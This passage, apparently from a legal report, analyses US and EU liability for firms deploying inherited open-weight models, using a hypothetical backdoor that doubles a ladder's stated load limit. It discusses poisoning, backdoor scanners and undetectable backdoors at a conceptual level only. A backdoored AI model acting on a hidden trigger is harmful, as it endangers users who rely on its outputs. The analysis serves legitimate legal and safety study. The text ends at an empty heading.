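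Buick also knew that the dealer would resell the car and that the buyer would drive it without testing the wheels. Similarly, the firm knows that shops publish its descriptions and that shoppers cannot check the model used to produce them.

Buick's best excuse was its supplier's record. Chief Judge Bartlett noted in dissent that Imperial had supplied 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved to be made of defective wood before the accident. Cardozo replied that the maker of a finished product must still subject its components to "ordinary and simple tests". The firm's excuse is much weaker, because its uploader has no record at all. Even a popular model lacks the kind of record Imperial had, because every download is the same file, whereas each wheel was made separately and 80,000 good ones were evidence of a good factory. A million trouble-free downloads show how the model behaves in ordinary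 use, but they reveal little about a backdoor if nobody has typed the trigger.

Cardozo did not require every buyer to inspect. He distinguished Buick from a mere dealer, and from a bridge company that, in an earlier case, had bought a tool for one of its workers. The bridge company was not in the business of making tools, so its reliance on the toolmaker was "proper and almost inevitable". A company that downloads a model to summarise its own meetings resembles the bridge company, while one that sells a product built on the model resembles Buick. A fine-tuner resembles Buick even more, because it has also modified the component.

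The comparison is weakest on testing. Ordinary and simple tests exist for some defects in weights, such as changes caused by fine-tuning and certain kinds of backdoor, but none can rule out illegal images in the training data. A malicious uploader might also design a model to pass inspection, whereas no one designed Buick's wheel to do so.

Cardozo wrote that the duty to inspect varies with the nature of the thing and grows with the probability of danger. If a part cannot be tested and its failure could kill someone, a careful manufacturer might not use it at all. A court could therefore find a deployer negligent for choosing a stranger's modified model over the original, even if no available test would have found the defect and the deployer had no duty to inspect for it.

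Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the wheel maker. He thought the car maker's failure to inspect might make the wheel maker's negligence too remote from the accident. He also discussed the older case of *Loop v. Litchfield*, in which a manufacturer had pointed out a flaw in a balance wheel to a buyer who wanted something cheap. The manufacturer was not liable to the person who later leased the machine. Developers of open-weight models often recommend that deployers test a model before using it, and could similarly argue that they left the final check to the deployer. If that argument succeeded and the deployer also showed that no reasonable test would have revealed the defect, the victim would have nobody to sue for negligence.

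### When nobody in the industry tests

If hardly any company of the firm's size scans the weights it downloads, that would help the firm but would not settle whether it was negligent. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while under tow by tugboats. Working radios would have brought the tugs' captains a storm warning in time to seek shelter, but the tugs had none. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

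*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains the tugboat ruling by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. It infers that courts can look beyond common practice in AI too, and use voluntary standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* to judge what is reasonable. A company might therefore be negligent for ignoring a standard that no statute requires it to follow.

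A backdoor scanner is less dependable than a radio because it can miss entire types of backdoor. *Hooper* therefore gives a claimant a strong argument if the firm skipped an inexpensive scan suited to its model, but much less support for requiring a scan that nobody has tried on the relevant type of model, such as the firm's model for text and images.

### Defective parts and sealed packages

Since the 1960s American courts have also allowed claims over defective products without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises the rules. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the seller was, so Buick would today be liable for a rotten wheel even if it had inspected the wheel perfectly. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced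 its foreseeable risks, a test close to negligence.

A backdoor does not fit neatly into either category, manufacturing defect or design defect. If somebody planted it by poisoning web pages, the finished model departs from what its developer intended, which resembles a manufacturing defect. But manufacturing defects normally affect only some units, while every copy of the weights contains the backdoor. If the uploader planted it, it was part of the uploader's design but not the firm's. The classification matters to the firm because clean test results would be no defence for a manufacturing defect, whereas for a design defect the court would consider which risks were foreseeable and what a better design would have been.

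Under Section 5 of the Restatement, a company that sells or distributes a component is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes harm. The company is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating a sound component into a product, and the integration makes the product defective. A model with a backdoor is arguably defective in itself. A general-purpose model that writes well but gives poor medical advice may be a sound component that a deployer has put to the wrong use. In that case, the upstream developer would be liable only if it had helped build the medical product, which a developer who only publishes weights does not do.

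The component rule covers only those in the business of selling or distributing components, so it may not cover a hobbyist who uploads one model. A victim who cannot find the uploader cannot use the rule against them, and will sue the firm instead.

Some states protect sellers who had no reasonable way to find a defect. North Carolina bars most product claims against a seller who acquired and sold the goods in a sealed container, or who had no reasonable opportunity for an inspection that would have revealed the defect. Maryland requires the seller to show that it neither knew of the defect nor could have discovered it with reasonable care, and that it had not altered the product.

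A company that downloads weights can examine every number in the file, so in one sense the weights are not sealed. North Carolina's wording fits this situation better because it depends on whether an inspection would have revealed the problem. A company reselling an unmodified model from a known developer could plausibly rely on that wording, if the weights count as a product at all.

The thirty-person firm probably could not claim this protection. It altered the model by fine-tuning it, and under both statutes the seller loses its protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the reach of the state's courts. Maryland also withdraws the protection if the claimant cannot identify the manufacturer. The legislatures evidently wanted the victim to have someone to sue. The uploader's anonymity therefore worsens the firm's legal position, even though it is also one reason the firm knew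 so little.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability requires a product, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as one. A Florida case tested whether chatbots qualify. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court allowed most of the case to proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

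Conway accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She was also unconvinced, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

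The claim against Google is more relevant to inherited weights because it concerned a company further up the supply chain. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the app. According to Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the allegations behind this theory include that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". A separate claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' alleged misconduct also survived (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*).

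A court deciding a motion to dismiss considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Google's alleged role was also much larger than an ordinary upstream developer's. Goldman notes that Google had licensed Character Technologies' technology, hired its key engineers and supplied cloud services. A developer that publishes weights and never hears of the firm using them has not participated in building that firm's product, so a claimant would have to show that the weights themselves were defective.

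In January 2026, before trial, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 13 October, after what CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes as a wave of claims over its app. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had also had significant revenue struggles. If a deployer has run out of money, a future claimant may need the component theory to reach a defendant who can pay.

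### Legislation on the defendant's state of mind

One state law and two federal proposals would change what a victim has to prove, or what a defendant may argue.

| Measure | Required state of mind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Unchanged, but no defendant may argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate) | Depends on the type of claim; a deployer that substantially modifies a product answers as a developer | With the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025; not law |
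| SAFE AI Act (U.S. House) | No intent that the model should act as it did | Discussion draft; not law |

AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers the upstream developer, the uploader and the firm. It does not make any of them liable, because the claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could not answer the ladder claim by arguing that the model had acted by itself. It could argue that a hidden backdoor was unforeseeable, which is a different argument in law, although the two may sound similar to a jury. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

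Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. The firm's liability could depend on whether fine-tuning on 20,000 listings was a substantial modification. The fine-tuning falls far below the computation threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, but a court in an injury case would probably care more about how the training changed the model's behaviour than about how much computation it took.

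Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would also invalidate some terms that limit a developer's liability. Licences for open weights usually disclaim all liability, so the bill could help a deployer recover its losses from an identifiable upstream developer.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It mainly sets safety requirements for the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer could not escape such a rule by showing that it never intended the action. However, negligence also covers unintended harm, so the word "unintended" does not by itself make liability strict.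 The thirty-person firm did not develop a frontier model, so it would be an unlikely defendant. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could still adopt stricter rules.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, proposed in October 2026, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

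### The case for negligence and the case for strict liability

Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software liability, argued in 2024 that negligence is the right standard for AI because it focuses on the people who build and manage a system and on what they did. The standard also rewards companies with inherited weights for taking care. A firm would have a defence if it had compared its model before and after fine-tuning, run a suitable scan and kept the results, but not if it had done nothing and a test would have found the problem.

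Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) contains the best reply. Negligence does not cover harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen, and AI systems make errors that their users often cannot anticipate or understand. The customer who fell off the ladder would get nothing if a backdoor was a remote possibility and no reasonable test would have revealed it. Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, but normally only if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant was responsible for the cause. A backdoor can get into a model even when everyone is careful, and this one got in while someone else had the weights.

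Defenders of negligence can answer that choosing an undocumented model may itself be careless. They can also answer that the standard of care rises as tests improve, as *Hooper* shows, although that would help later victims more than the first ones.

In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell made the classic argument for strict liability, that a company liable only for negligence has no reason to do less of a risky activity once it has taken reasonable care. If it must also pay for the accidents that care doesn't prevent, it will consider whether the activity is worth the risk. It might then pay for a well-documented model instead of taking a free one from a stranger. Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed that courts treat developing advanced, unpredictable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, to which strict liability already applies. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict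 Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues.

That reasoning suits a large upstream developer better than a small deployer, because the developer controls the training and can spend more on safety. The deployer can choose another model or leave the market, but it cannot make the weights any safer, and it knows too little to estimate the cost of keeping them. It also cannot pay more than it owns. If one accident could cost $50 million and the deployer is worth $2 million, the threat of liability reflects only a small part of the possible harm. Compulsory insurance would help, although insurers would have little experience to base premiums on.

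Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for harm caused by its customers' products might well prefer to sell those products itself and keep the profit. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the price of free weights leaves out any losses borne by accident victims.

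A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would exempt deployers and hold the upstream developer liable. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment or derivative model for five years. This would strongly favor the thirty-person firm, but the developer would have to pay for harm from modifications it never saw. The bill's defenders could respond that the developer chose to make a release it could not reverse. The word "foreseeable" also brings back some of the dispute about knowledge that strict liability is supposed to avoid, because a developer will insist that nobody could have predicted the effects of a stranger's fine-tuning.

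Another model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Fine-tuners would then have good reason to keep a copy of the model as they received it, because comparing it with their modified version could show whether their changes or the original weights caused the harm.

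*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour for open models, tied to testing and certification, as a compromise. It would give developers a reason to test without facing open-ended liability, and give deployers something better than a model card to rely on. But a certificate would apply only to the weights the examiner tested. If an unknown uploader then trained them further on "curated data", the firm would need a new test to know whether the certified results still held.

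## The EU Product Liability Directive: liability for defects whoever knew of them

American courts are still working out whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats it as one. The directive makes the manufacturer of defective software liable for certain injuries and losses, regardless of what the manufacturer knew about the defect or how carefully it worked. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault.

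The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording in May, which said "after 9 December" and would have left products released on that day covered by neither directive. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. It may be hard to date a model, because the directive applies according to when someone first made the product available on the EU market and doesn't specify whether this happens once for a model file, on its release, or again with every download.

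### Late national laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had prepared drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's public consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

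Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind only states. The country's courts must interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but the wording may not allow them to cover software.

### Software as a product

The directive defines products to include software. Under its recitals, this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The thirty-person firm's subscription service is therefore a product, and the firm is its manufacturer because it developed the service and sells it under its own name.

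The directive is less clear about weights on their own. According to the recitals, "information" is not a product, and neither is the content of an e-book or mere source code. A developer might argue that a file of weights is information because it does nothing until another program runs it. But the weights largely determine what the finished software does, and the directive's definition of a component covers any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product, so weights inside a commercial service almost certainly qualify as components.

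The exclusion of information is a bigger obstacle for the customer who fell off a ladder because a backdoor had doubled the maximum load in the ladder's description. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The firm would argue that its description is also only information. The customer would reply that the claim concerns the program that wrote the description, whereas a newspaper only prints what its columnists write. No court has decided this point for generative AI. The firm's argument would be much weaker if its model controlled a machine, such as a warehouse robot.

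### What makes it defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the terms of service about possible errors will not protect the manufacturer.

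A backdoor that can put people in danger is very probably a defect, since people don't expect software to have a hidden trigger. The firm remains fully liable to the victim even if an outsider types the trigger. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. A judgment against one company that uses the weights could therefore help claimants against every other company that uses them.

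### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The new directive drops the old €500 deduction for property damage, as Januschewsky notes, so they can also claim for small property losses.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
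| The customer breaks a leg falling off the ladder | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| The fall smashes a laptop the customer uses for work and at home | Yes; only property used exclusively for work is outside |
| A backdoor deletes a shopper's family photographs | Yes, unless the shopper can get them back at no cost |
| A backdoor leaks a shopper's address | No; data protection law applies |
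| A client of the firm loses sales | No; this is purely financial loss |
| The model discriminates against some shoppers | No, unless this also causes one of the listed harms |
| A photographer's pictures turn up in the training data | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

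The directive therefore does little about illegal training data. The recitals exclude privacy infringements and purely financial losses as grounds for a claim, and copyright infringement is not on the list of damage. The definition of a defect concerns safety, so training data matters only as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour. A model trained on stolen photographs or abuse images may still write product descriptions without endangering the people who use it. A survivor of abuse might claim for psychological injury if a model reproduced their likeness and a doctor certified the harm, but that claim would rest on the model's output.

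### Who is liable along the chain

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market. If the unknown person who uploaded the firm's model weights is a hobbyist, the injured customer probably has no claim against the uploader under the directive. The customer can sue the firm instead, because a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. National law would still allow a claim against an uploader who planted the backdoor on purpose, if the customer could find them.

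Large developers have a weaker case for the exclusion. The directive treats a free product as commercial if the supplier provides it in the course of business, which plainly covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service. Open weights may also not qualify as open-source software. A licence that restricts large companies probably does not qualify, as under the AI Act's exemption, and if the developer keeps the training data private, it is debatable whether the weights count as the openly shared "source code" that the recitals require.

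If the exclusion does not apply, the developer is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, even if it has never heard of the firm. The customer can collect the full amount from either company. A disclaimer in the developer's licence has no effect on the customer's claim, but it may matter if the firm pays and then tries to recover the money from the developer, because the directive leaves that dispute largely to national law.

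A company that resells weights unmodified, under the original name, is only a distributor. It becomes liable if no manufacturer, importer or similar company established in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A reseller that took its copy from an anonymous account may have nobody to name, and could then be liable because it doesn't know where the weights came from.

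### When a fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The thirty-person firm is a manufacturer even without this rule, so the rule matters more for a company that fine-tunes a commercial model and releases the result as a model.

Such a company escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. For example, a garage that replaced a car's brakes could show that the defect was in the steering. A fine-tuner will find this much harder, because ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights slightly. LoRA adds only a few weights, but they take part in the model's calculations, so it is still hard to call any behaviour unaffected. The exemption refers only to modifiers, so a company that builds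 inherited weights into its own product as a component may not be able to use it.

The directive uses product safety law's threshold for a "substantial" change where one exists. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the EU's AI Act is the relevant product safety law for AI and takes precedence over the general rules for consumer products. On their reading, a company whose modification makes it a new "provider" under the AI Act would automatically be a new manufacturer under the directive. The same legal concept would apply under both laws, so a fine-tuner would need only one assessment.

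They also propose their own test, compute and consequence scanning, for when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. A fine-tuner would normally become one by reaching the European Commission's threshold of one third of the original computation. A fine-tuner below the threshold would also become one if a structured review of who might be harmed, and how, revealed major risks from the modification. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product can fail.

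| Modification | Substantial under their test? |
|---|---|
| Letting the model look up documents in an ordinary company archive | No |
| Brief fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning on biased or hateful material | Yes, however little computation it takes |
| Changing the weights to remove safeguards | Yes, without compelling measures against the risk |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Treated as an entirely new model |

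The firm's 20,000 product listings would probably count as harmless data, though listings for food supplements with false health claims might not. The harmfulness of the data is a better measure of danger than computation alone, but reviewing the data cannot reliably predict what training on it will do. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on the size of a dataset, but a fine-tuner usually discovers such a change by testing the new model, and the lighter procedure they propose for small companies requires little testing.

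Aligning the two laws could also backfire. If courts accepted the alignment but used only the Commission's threshold, hardly any fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by modifying a model, even by removing all of its safeguards. The AI Act also defines a substantial modification in terms of the original conformity assessment, which only high-risk systems undergo. A court dealing with an ordinary model might therefore use the directive's own definition. An anonymous uploader has presumably made no risk assessment that could have foreseen the change, so the court would mainly consider whether the change made the model more dangerous, whatever the fine-tuner knew.

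To divide responsibility between companies, Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model. Suppose the original gets the load limit wrong in 2 of 1,000 descriptions and the fine-tuned version in 14 of 1,000. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so fine-tuning probably accounts for about six in seven of the fine-tuned model's errors. Both companies contributed and could be liable. The comparison does not help with a backdoor unless the testers know the trigger. It also does not reduce what the firm owes the customer, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective component as well as for its own changes.

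### Evidence and presumptions

The firm's knowledge does not affect whether it is liable, but the outcome of the trial can depend on its records. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which can include documents the defendant has to compile. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

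The firm would have to produce its test results, its download records and probably its emails about the model. It does not have the uploader's training records, so failing to produce them should not trigger the presumption. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A claimant who wants the original developer's records may therefore have to sue the developer as well.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A program that doubles the load limit printed on a ladder arguably malfunctions just as obviously. If so, the customer would not have to find the backdoor or even suspect one. If the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also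 presumes that the defect caused it.

A further presumption applies in complex cases. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, despite the disclosed evidence, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works. Hacker and Holweg call this a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof", whereas the recitals describe it as a way of avoiding a reversal. The recitals' description fits the wording better, because the claimant must still show likelihood and the defendant may rebut the presumption.

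How much the presumption helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so "likely" is a much easier standard. The presumption may change little in Ireland, where claimants already need only show that their account is more likely than not. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient than its text.

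To rebut these presumptions, the firm would have to show that its software worked safely or that something else caused the fall. Proof that nobody at the firm knew of a problem would not help.

### The undiscoverable-defect defence

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the closest the directive comes to accepting ignorance as an excuse, but the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. The recitals refer to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible" and expressly exclude what the particular company knew, so a small firm gets no allowance for its size.

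"Accessible" does set some limit. In a 1997 case on the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice said that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know of research that an academic in Manchuria had published only in Chinese in a local journal. That example is less convincing today for companies that use Chinese weights and can have a paper translated in seconds.

The directive also takes account of scientific knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can update the product. The firm runs its service from its own computers and can replace the model at any time. If researchers publish a scanner next year that finds the backdoor, the firm probably cannot use the defence for injuries after that.

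A firm that relies on the defence bears the burden of proof. It would need experts to show that no method known at the time could have found this backdoor in this model. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would not be enough, because it shows only that one method missed the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no efficient test can find a backdoor, which would support the defence, but their strongest result covers only simple models.

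The firm must also know what the defect was. If the court has presumed a defect because the program obviously malfunctioned, the firm has to find the cause before it can prove that nobody could have discovered it earlier. A company that does not know why its model doubled the load limit is unlikely to be able to prove this.

Missing documentation does not by itself establish the defence that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Suppose an attacker had planted a backdoor through poisoned web pages, and someone with the training data could have found those pages with known methods. The defect was then discoverable, even if the firm never had the data, because the text makes no exception for a company that lacked access to the evidence. The attacker's own knowledge should not defeat the defence, however, because it was secret and therefore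 not accessible to others.

The hardest question is whether a producer is liable for a defect it could not have found if the general danger was known. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The producer argued that no inspection could have found it, but the court refused the defence because the danger of such cracks was well known. In 2001 the English High Court ruled similarly on blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the infection, though for part of the period no test could identify which bags did.

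On that reasoning the firm would lose, because researchers have warned about backdoors in models for years. The firm could reply that the bottle and the blood were bad items in an otherwise sound supply, whereas every copy of its model has the same flaw, so the backdoor is more like an unknown design fault, which the defence is meant to cover. A claimant would answer that the supply is all the models on Hugging Face, and that the firm's model is one bad item in it, like one bag of infected blood. The directive's wording gives the firm some support, because it refers to discovering the particular defect, but the precedents favour the claimant.

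States may also exclude the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it for all products, while Hungary limits the defence for medicines and Germany limits it for genetically engineered products. A state that wants a new exclusion must confine it to specific categories of products, justify it in the public interest, and normally wait up to six months for the European Commission's opinion. A state could try to introduce such an exclusion for AI models. Under EU rules, the law of the victim's home country usually governs a claim if the product was sold there. A firm could therefore be liable to a customer in Helsinki for an undetectable backdoor but not to a customer in Munich for the same one.

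### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People whose losses fall outside the directive have to rely on other laws, often national rules that require fault. Under those rules, what the company knew matters again. Hacker and Holweg discuss a 2013 German judgment on Google's autocomplete feature, which suggests search terms as people type. The court held that Google had to act once it learned that a suggestion violated someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to companies that fine-tune or deploy language models.

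In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made causation easier to prove. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, courts would, under certain conditions, have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence. A claimant would still have had to show that the duty of care required a deployer to test or investigate its weights, and the proposal left that question largely to existing law.

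The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later defended the decision by saying that states implement directives differently and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules (Euronews, 2025). Axel Voss, who was handling the proposal in the European Parliament, said that companies would now face a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" (Euronews, 2025). A 2024 study for the Parliament had suggested replacing the proposal with a regulation on software liability, which would reduce these differences by applying directly in every member state (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

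Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the argument resumed in October 2026. Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not give victims a general right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. For physical injuries, EU law already makes the manufacturer of a defective AI product liable, much as it does the charger's manufacturer. The withdrawal matters more to someone whom a model falsely calls a criminal. That person may have to prove under national law that the deployer was at fault and that the fault led to the false statement, even if whoever trained the weights has the only useful evidence.

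## Provenance attestation: what signed records and training proofs could show

Under nearly every liability rule, whoever trained a set of weights holds the most useful evidence about them. An attestation, a signed or technically verifiable statement about how somebody made the weights, could pass some of that evidence to people further down the supply chain. Without one, even paying customers of a well-known product may not learn which model they are using.

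### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Anysphere had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company quickly blocked it again.

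Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted leaving it out had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company, so nobody had stolen anything. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

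Fynn identified the model because someone at Cursor had forgotten to change its ID. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. Customers had no access to the weights, so if the ID had been changed, they would have needed a statistical test or honest disclosure from the supplier to learn where the model came from.

The base model's name also identified only part of what went into Composer 2. Robinson put the base's share of the total computation at about a quarter, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as Moonshot's. That is about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, and would make Cursor the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. The next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its extra training data as undisclosed.

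In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used Cursor as a case study. They warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosing its origin. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that their recommendations include a provenance standard and a bill of materials for AI. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor may now drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

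### Declarations and bills of materials

A model card is the weakest kind of record. It takes an hour or two to write and proves only that an account posted some text. An anonymous author risks almost nothing by posting a false card, though an identifiable company could face a claim for misrepresentation.

The public training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act are somewhat better because a regulator can fine a provider for a false one. Under the template the Commission published in July 2025, providers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A deployer could learn from such a summary that a developer had used LAION-5B, but not whether the developer had properly removed the illegal entries or whether one scraped domain contained a few hundred poisoned pages.

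A bill of materials puts the same kind of information in a form that software can search. It lists the base model, datasets, licences and tools, ideally with a cryptographic hash to identify each one exactly. The two main formats for ordinary software, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. The entries are still only claims, and SPDX has a standard value, NOASSERTION, for facts the author doesn't vouch for. The thirty-person firm would have to enter NOASSERTION next to "curated data", and that entry would also be evidence that the firm had noticed the gap.

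Bills of materials are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. When Thiel published his findings on LAION-5B, a company with complete bills of materials could have searched for every affected model it used. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than trivial ways, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A company with that many models needs an inventory before it can respond to a warning about any of them.

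### Signatures

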